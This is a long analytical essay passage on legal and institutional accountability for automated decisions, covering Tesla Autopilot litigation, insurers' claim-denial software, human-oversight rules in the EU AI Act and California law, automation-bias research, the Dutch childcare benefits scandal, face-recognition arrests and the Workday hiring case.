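On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer the car and control its speed, but Tesla tells drivers to keep paying attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car ran a stop sign at 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Like Uber's software, Autopilot had detected what was ahead, including the stop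 sign and the parked car.

Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in April 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In 2025 a jury found McGee primarily responsible for the crash but also found Tesla liable. The $243 million verdict against the company consisted of $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, and about $43 million in compensation.

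McGee was at least as obvious a candidate for the crumple zone as Vasquez. He owned the car and was speeding through a junction while looking for his phone. Tesla also put responsibility on the driver in its public statements. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying in 2015 that a new steering feature was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", and then that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. The jury accepted that McGee was mostly at fault but still held Tesla liable for its part.

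Juries don't publish their reasons, so the appeal is the clearest guide to what is at stake. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber and its allies want the court to throw out the verdict, which they say stretches product liability into a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Their argument has some merit, because manufacturers need to know in advance what the law expects of them. But if no company could be liable for leaving out a feature that its competitors also left out, the whole industry could leave it out indefinitely.

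Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues separately against the $200 million in punitive damages. The foundation, which supports Tesla, says that such damages are for wrongdoing, that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The finding about the driver does little to support its case, because two parties can both behave badly and the one who behaves less badly may still deserve punishment. The main dispute is whether Tesla's choices were reprehensible or only mistaken. The appeal court could uphold the compensation and strike out the punitive damages. The victims would then still have a substantial award, and the court would have treated Tesla as having made a defective product rather than as having done something wicked.

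The case is also more informative than the one in Tempe because the plaintiffs took it to a verdict. If they had settled, as Herzberg's family did, the public would know much less about how a jury weighs a driver's carelessness against a manufacturer's.

### Moving responsibility to a company

In both crashes, the person in the driver's seat was supposed to step in. Elish reports that Google's self-driving project abandoned this arrangement because its engineers decided they could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does nearly all the driving and a human must handle rare emergencies. If nobody is expected to step in, there is no driver to blame, and the law has to name someone else in advance.

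Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this in several steps, which the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and Carrilho, in *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, summarise:

1. The government authorises a vehicle for automated use if it passes a "self-driving test", and the authorisation must identify the feature that passes.
2. Every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how it drives.
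3. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives.
4. If the car has no such person, a licensed operator must run it.
5. If the car injures someone, an insurer pays under an earlier Act of 2018. Where a company has broken a requirement and a road user suffers for it, the government can also order the company to make amends, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

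The third step removes the crumple zone by statute, but it would not have helped either driver described above. Uber's car was a prototype that could not have passed any sensible test, and Autopilot needs a driver who supervises it. In Britain, a driver in either position would still answer for the crash. Manufacturers therefore have some reason to sell cars that drive themselves almost all the time without seeking authorisation, since the customer then keeps the legal risk. Rules against marketing such cars as self-driving are meant to limit this, because a driver who believes the car doesn't need supervision will stop watching the road.

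However, a family could receive its money promptly and still find that there was no driver to prosecute, which is the retribution gap Danaher described. Whether that matters will depend on how severely regulators punish the company. If they revoke an authorisation after a preventable death, the family may feel that someone has answered for it. If they impose only a small fine, the family would probably wish that a driver could still be prosecuted under the old driving offences.

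JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* noted in early 2026 that many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Digital Policy Alert also records that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, but the section on civil penalties for breaking them did not, so companies can apply for permits before those penalties exist. The marketing restrictions start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, says the government has delayed full operation of the Act from 2026 to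 late 2027.

### What a regulator can do

Regulators can take every copy of faulty driving software off the road at once by suspending a company's permission to operate, whereas revoking a reckless driver's licence removes only one driver. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission eight days after Herzberg's death. The suspension was largely symbolic, because Uber had stopped testing in all its cities the day after the crash.

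The state had done very little beforehand. It did not require companies to show how they would manage the risk of a crash or an inattentive safety driver, and the NTSB criticized it in 2019 for still not doing so. The federal government asked companies to submit safety assessments voluntarily. The NTSB recommended making them compulsory but had no power to order it.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time a human driver takes over from the software. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a campaign group's press release, compares the results for 2025. Test cars from Nuro, which is supplying the technology for a new Uber robotaxi service, averaged 646 miles between disengagements, compared with 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox. The comparison is rough, since a company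 that tests on harder streets or tells its drivers to be cautious will look worse. Still, Nuro's average had fallen from 2,044 miles the year before. A regulator who sees a drop like that can ask for an explanation before anybody is hurt, but nobody in Arizona's government had comparable figures for Uber in March 2018.

### Why cars are easier than most AI

A car crash leaves a lot of evidence. Four nights after Herzberg's death, the police took the same car back to the same road at the same hour and measured how far away a driver could see an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. The logs recorded the software's classifications to a tenth of a second, and engineers could rerun the crash with the software changed. Few other automated decisions can be replayed like this under the same conditions.

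Even here, the evidence depended on Uber's cooperation. The NTSB could confirm the car's speed and movements from Volvo's own recorders, but only Uber's data showed that the software had classified a woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. If Uber had kept no such logs, or had refused to hand them over, investigators would have known that the car failed to brake but not why. A law requiring companies to keep these records and share them after a crash is at least as valuable as a law about who pays.

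Self-driving cars also arrived in a world already organised to deal with cars, and none of the arrangements required anyone to settle whether a machine can be responsible. Cars have registered owners, so nobody had to search for the operator as they did with the OpenClaw agent, and governments were used to deciding who may drive. Insurance matters most to the victims, because few private drivers could pay for a death or a lifetime of care from their savings. In Britain, the insurer must pay without waiting for a court to decide which engineer was careless.

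They can also be undone. Consumer Watchdog reports that Uber has filed a ballot measure in California to limit liability for its drivers and its driverless cars, by restricting injured people's right to hire lawyers on contingency, where the lawyer takes a share of the award instead of billing the client during the case. Someone in Herzberg's position, with no home address and presumably little money, could have a complete recording of the crash and a wealthy company to sue, but no lawyer willing to take the case.

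## Health insurance denials: when human review is a signature

A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay may have only a letter, which may not show whether a doctor or a computer program made the decision. Two lawsuits accuse large American insurers of promising that a doctor would decide and then leaving the decision to software. Both companies say that doctors do decide, so the dispute is largely about how much a doctor must do before her approval counts as a decision.

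### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system, PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna rejects this account. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. PxDx may well be too simple to count as AI, but the important question for the patient is what the doctor adds to the program's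 result, and that question would be the same if the program were much more sophisticated.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding about how PxDx works. California law allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors approve or deny the claims. Drozd answered that, on the facts alleged, the algorithm makes the denials, and that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee it.

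Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer testified that Cigna sends patients a separate letter for every PxDx denial, and that these three had received none. The three plaintiffs suspected that Cigna was hiding its use of the system but had no evidence. The judge also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*.

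The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the two remaining plaintiffs could represent other patients. It had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials ProPublica counted.

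### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He was receiving physical therapy in early July, and UnitedHealth later stopped covering his care. He has since died, and his estate is the first named plaintiff in a class action in Minnesota. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms this outline but denies any wrongdoing.

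Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment, and that employees who departed from the estimates risked being fired. They also allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed.

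Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. The same caution applies to ProPublica's report, citing a congressional letter to Cigna, that about 80% of one set of denials were overturned. But a high reversal rate suggests that the first review missed something a second reviewer could see, and patients too ill to appeal never get the second review.

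UnitedHealth's fullest account of nH Predict is in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who appear to be mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and nursing facilities. They can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on the tool.

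If that is accurate, UnitedHealth's system is much better than the one ProPublica described at Cigna. But the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay. The tool can therefore influence when a doctor considers whether the patient should go home, even if the doctor decides independently. An estimate of 17 days might prompt a review on day 15 that would otherwise have happened a week later. UnitedHealth says the coordinator is responsible for the schedule, so it is important to know how often coordinators depart from the estimate.

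The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed only two of the seven claims to continue. Federal Medicare law overrode the other five, including the claim of bad faith. The remaining two are contract claims, which could continue because UnitedHealth's insurance documents had told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that had not made that promise might have avoided the suit altogether.

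The court also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few who got near the final stage so that no case could reach a judge. If that is true, a patient could win repeatedly without any forum examining the practice.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose who developed nH Predict, whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, what incentives the coordinators had and what the company's AI Review Board knew. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) did not require the source code or the underlying data. That limit seems reasonable in a case about whether doctors made the decisions, though it would be a poor one in a case about whether the estimates were accurate.

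The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth, the company that runs nH Predict. The software may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so we can't tell from the timing which was responsible. The case was still undecided in September 2026, with the plaintiffs' expert evidence due on 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

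### What makes a reviewer a real check

A reviewer needs five things to be a real check on a system:

1. **Time.** A ProPublica article that the campaign group PNHP reposted describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Debby Day, who worked there as a medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in four minutes. Some claims need less, but the reviewer has to be able to slow down when one needs more.
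2. **Information.** A doctor who sees only that a test doesn't match a diagnosis can confirm that the program applied its rule. She needs the patient's file to see whether the rule makes sense for this patient.
3. **Competence.** A medical licence is not enough if a dermatologist is judging how long a stroke patient needs rehabilitation.
4. **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer must be able to reject the system's recommendation without first persuading the people who bought the system.
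5. **No penalty for refusing.** Formal authority is worth little if an employee who uses it misses her targets or loses her job, as the plaintiffs in Minnesota allege could happen.

The fifth condition is the easiest to overlook because the problem may not show in the software or the job description. An insurer could give its doctors full authority to overrule a tool and still rank them each month by how many cases they close. The Minnesota court's order on incentives may therefore prove more informative than the source code would have been.

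### The European rule and the Californian rule

The European Union's AI Act covers some of these conditions. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems and is mainly addressed to the provider, the Act's word for the developer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

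- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make certain decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. Under a rule like that, the three Californian plaintiffs would not have had to guess whether PxDx had reviewed their claims.

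These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a private insurer's claims software may fall outside the rules, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and decisions about public benefits, but doesn't expressly mention private insurance claims.

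California instead specifies who must make the decision. Its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, builds on the law that Judge Drozd applied. An insurer may use AI to help review claims, but the tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on data about groups. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

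| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum, though "support" might include it | No minimum |
| Information | Overseers must be able to interpret the output and understand the system's limits | The decision must reflect the patient's own records and circumstances |
| Competence | Necessary competence and training | A licence and competence in the clinical issues |
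| Authority to refuse | Power to override, with the necessary authority | The clinician makes the decision |
| No penalty for refusing | Not expressly covered | Not expressly covered |

California's rule is clearer for a patient, because she can ask which doctor denied her claim and what that doctor read. The European rule also covers the developer who decides what the reviewer sees on screen. Neither rule sets a minimum review time. If courts follow Drozd's reasoning, a signature after 1.2 seconds may not count as a physician's decision, but the case would be much harder if an insurer raised the average to 40 seconds.

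California's SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in the state when the law was in force, because the Minnesota court held that federal law overrides most state-law claims about Medicare Advantage.

### Do overseers catch the errors?

Both rules assume that a suitable person, given the chance, will notice when the system is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how these professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system that discriminated and others with advice from one designed to be fair.

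The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In later interviews, some said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests a problem that training about automation bias wouldn't solve, since an overseer may notice an unfair recommendation and accept it because she thinks her employer would want her to.

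Medical experiments show the effect of a wrong answer more directly:

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography* | 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI | The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong; for the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46% |
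| Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* | 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients in written cases | Accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points with a systematically biased model |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with errors planted in the AI's advice on three of them for half the doctors | Accuracy was 73% with the planted errors and 85% without; the adjusted difference was 14 points |

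Experience helped in the first study, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. In the second, showing some clinicians an image explaining what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce the damage. The doctors in the third had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. These results weaken the case for rules that rely on training and explanations, the two remedies Article 14 seems to encourage.

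No real patient was at risk in these experiments, and a doctor who knows that someone might die could be more careful. But errors may be rare in real reviews, which makes them harder to catch, and most experiments remove this difficulty. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has agreed with a system 200 times in a row is in a situation like the 1% condition, and so is an officer who checks targets proposed by military software.

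### Green's objection and the best reply to it

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Ben Green (not the Green who criticised the report on the Uber crash) had argued that rules requiring human oversight were failing. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight required of them. It also argued that the policies give agencies an excuse to use flawed systems while shifting the blame to frontline staff, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

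Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He did not conclude that governments should remove the humans. His proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. Cigna, rather than patients, would have to show whether its doctors catch wrong denials.

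Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and still deny that people are generally unable to do the job. Their best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had their own information about the family, including what the caller had said, while a doctor who never opens the file has no comparable information about the patient.

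Larger-scale evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. Software sorted mammograms by risk and highlighted suspicious areas, and one or two radiologists then read each scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this arrangement found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more false alarms. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and software, so it cannot show how often the radiologists corrected the software. But it does show that a health service can test a form of oversight before relying on it, and that good oversight need not take more staff time.

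Some designs also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to try several, such as one that made them decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses software based on what its staff like may well pick the wrong one.

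An insurer could run a similar test fairly cheaply by adding claims it knows it should pay to the reviewers' queue, marked for denial, and counting how many the doctors approve. Airports already do something like this when they project images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens their staff watch. A regulator could require insurers to submit the results, and a court could use them to decide whether a doctor's review was genuine without settling how many seconds are enough.

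Staffing is the more expensive part. Reviewing 300,000 claims at four minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or roughly 60 doctors working full time for the two months, and Day's colleagues thought four minutes was too short for the requests they handled. For a cheap test, the doctor's time might cost more than the claim. Cigna could reasonably reply that nobody would want to pay premiums for that. But it could then pay such claims without a review, or ask California to let a published rule decide them while doctors check a sample, so that no doctor would have to sign for a decision she hadn't made.

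## People wrongly flagged: Dutch childcare benefits, face recognition, hiring and race

Dutch civil servants who checked childcare benefit claims could not find out why a computer model had selected a particular family for review, whereas a Cigna doctor who doubted a denial could at least have opened the patient's file. Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and immigrant and poor families suffered most.

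### What the Dutch model did

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for rich families to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that the tax authorities, who run the benefit, introduced in 2013:

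1. Its developers compared past applications that the authorities had classed as correct with those they had classed as incorrect.
2. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. One was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not citizens scored higher.
3. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. They sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant and suspended the family's payments.
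4. The civil servant asked the parents for more evidence and could label them fraudsters.

Because of the first step, the model could learn any prejudice in officials' earlier decisions. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejects this. A model that adds points for not being Dutch disadvantages foreigners even if it treats Moroccans and Canadians the same.

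### What the law and the officials did

The model selected families but did not set the amount they had to repay. The authorities could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share. If childcare cost €12,000 a year, the poorest parents would receive €11,520 and the richest about €4,000, so the same late payment would cost the poorest nearly three times as much.

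If the authorities had labelled either couple fraudsters, they would also have assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, because both couples owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked whether this assumption was true, and it prevented parents from repaying in instalments. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before reversing its position in 2019.

Officials themselves also discriminated. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, officials often gave no answer. The authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases.

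Even with a perfectly fair model, a forgotten signature could have ruined a family. If repayments had been proportionate and officials had explained their decisions, a wrongly selected family might have gone a few months without benefit and had a lot of paperwork. That would still have been unjust to the foreign parents whom the model selected more often, but far fewer of them would have lost their homes.

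*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article from the partisan Dutch news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a court case involving a mother of three. The authorities reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, some of it correctly. They then seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She told the court that she had lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute it.

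### Who answered for it

The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authorities' use of second nationalities was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authorities should have deleted their records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined them €2.75 million, setting aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach because the violations were so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

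In April 2022, the regulator issued the tax office a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* notes that much of the information on the list was wrong. An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Both fines were large by the regulator's standards, but fining a tax office mostly moves money between public accounts.

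A parliamentary committee had already concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The whole cabinet resigned the following month. The people at the top answered for everyone below them, as in one of Bovens's remedies for the problem of many hands. The consequence was real but mild for some, since an election was two months away and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next cabinet. The government had asked prosecutors to look into possible discrimination, but in January 2021 they declined to open a criminal investigation.

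Because responsibility was shared, almost everyone had an excuse, and none of these excuses depended on the algorithm. Officials could say the law required full repayment, judges could say parliament had written the law, and ministers could say their officials had not told them how bad things were.

Australia did more to identify individuals than the Netherlands, where the cabinet's collective resignation singled out no official. Australia's Robodebt scheme, introduced in 2015, spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded money back if the result didn't match what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly reported no income. The method was simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission, a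 public inquiry that can compel witnesses to appear, criticised ministers and senior officials by name, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings about him. It also referred individuals for possible civil or criminal proceedings in a sealed chapter. The following year, the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct, a modest penalty for a scheme that affected hundreds of thousands of people.

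### Compensation in 2026

The Dutch government offered every recognised victim at least €30,000. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), about 69,000 people had applied by March 2026, and the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them and paid them over €40,000 on average. About 19,000 parents had also claimed compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received it.

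The government wants to make an offer to all the remaining parents by the end of 2027. In September 2026, one foundation that handles claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026). *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that a bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for families and the municipalities that support them.

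Some of the delay in helping the real victims came from compensating the wrong people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources estimate that the government wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings. The government will not ask for the money back. That is probably right, because demanding €30,000 from people who accepted it in good faith would repeat much of the original injustice.

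The fixed payments also offered no redress for discrimination, as Amnesty International objected in 2021. In the case of the mother of three, the court held the state liable to her children as well, because the state could have foreseen the effect on the whole family. But the court treated her case as exceptional. Amnesty's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes a discriminatory algorithm at another agency, DUO, which pays Dutch student grants.

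### Face recognition and the photo line-up

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They accused him of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Hill (2020), in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, reconstructed how they came to suspect him:

1. The Michigan State Police compared a blurred image from the shop's security video with a database of about 49 million photographs. The software returned Williams's driving licence photograph as a possible match.
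2. They passed the result to Detroit's police with a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.
3. A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the video, and she picked Williams.
4. The police arrested him. When he held the image from the shop beside his own face, one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

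Everyone involved could blame somebody else. The state police had given a warning, and the contractor had only picked the face that looked most like the video. The detectives could say they had relied on a witness and, when the witness turned out to be wrong, that they had also relied on the computer.

The line-up was hardly independent evidence for the match. Even if software wrongly matched only one photograph in a million, a search of 49 million would produce about 49 strangers who all looked a lot like the thief. A witness who picked one of them would confirm only the resemblance. The risk of a false match also varies by race. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many falsely matched pairs of African American or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces, although the gap was much smaller for some of the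 most accurate algorithms.

Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police now need independent evidence before they can arrest someone based on a face recognition match or a line-up that directly follows one. This is better than a general instruction to be careful because it addresses the actual mistake.

But it applied only in Detroit. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, another Black man, after face recognition software matched him to a grainy image of a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. The woman then picked him from a set of photographs. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away at the time. The police held him for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. The New York police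 say they never arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition match, and in this case they also had the woman's identification.

### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

Unlike someone who is wrongly arrested, a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may not find out. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

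American employment law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer. Workday says its customers control the hiring process and make the decisions. An employer could reply that it had bought a respectable product and did not know how the product ranked people. If courts accepted both arguments, a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency and found too little support for a claim of intentional discrimination. But the statutes also cover an employer's agents. She held that Workday could be one if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. A company that sold only email or spreadsheet software would not be an agent, because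 it would not be doing work that employers traditionally do.

This seems a sensible boundary for liability. An employer that paid a person to reject half the applications would still be responsible, and so would that person if she discriminated. Workday can fairly object that a vendor shouldn't be liable for a requirement that a customer chose. But agency law doesn't release the employer from liability, so a court can still consider who set the requirement.

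In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so the group could be very large. The judge decided only that the applicants were similar enough to proceed together. The ruling did not address whether the software discriminated, and it did not cover Mobley's claim about race.

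### Proving that race was the reason

Race can affect a decision even if nobody records it. Mobley graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a program that had learned from an employer's past choices might mark down Morehouse graduates without receiving any information about race. The college would then be a proxy, or stand-in, for race. Anyone who could read the Dutch model's list of risk factors could see that it included citizenship, but the model also scored dozens of other factors, and low income or a shared address might have picked out many of the same families.

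Ashwini K.P., the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, warned in her 2024 report on AI to the Human Rights Council against treating technology as neutral, because systems that learn from the records of an unequal society can reproduce its inequalities. She wants governments to require human rights assessments that check explicitly for racial bias. The Dutch tax authorities made no such assessment before they started using their model. An assessment would very likely have caught the citizenship question, but catching a proxy also requires data on whom the system selects.

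The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gathered that kind of data. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes how it compared parents of foreign and of Dutch descent. For each process, it calculated the odds that a parent of foreign descent would be selected and divided them by the odds for a parent of Dutch descent. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The results for five of the six processes were:

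| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule for high benefits with a high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigations by a special anti-fraud team | 16.10 | Team disbanded |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist (estimate) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The remaining process, a calculation tool, had ratios of 1.69 and 1.19. A ratio of 8.39 means that if the model selected one in 100 parents of Dutch descent, it would select about eight in 100 parents of foreign descent. If nothing else explained the difference, seven of those eight would not have been selected had they been of Dutch descent, but nobody could say which seven.

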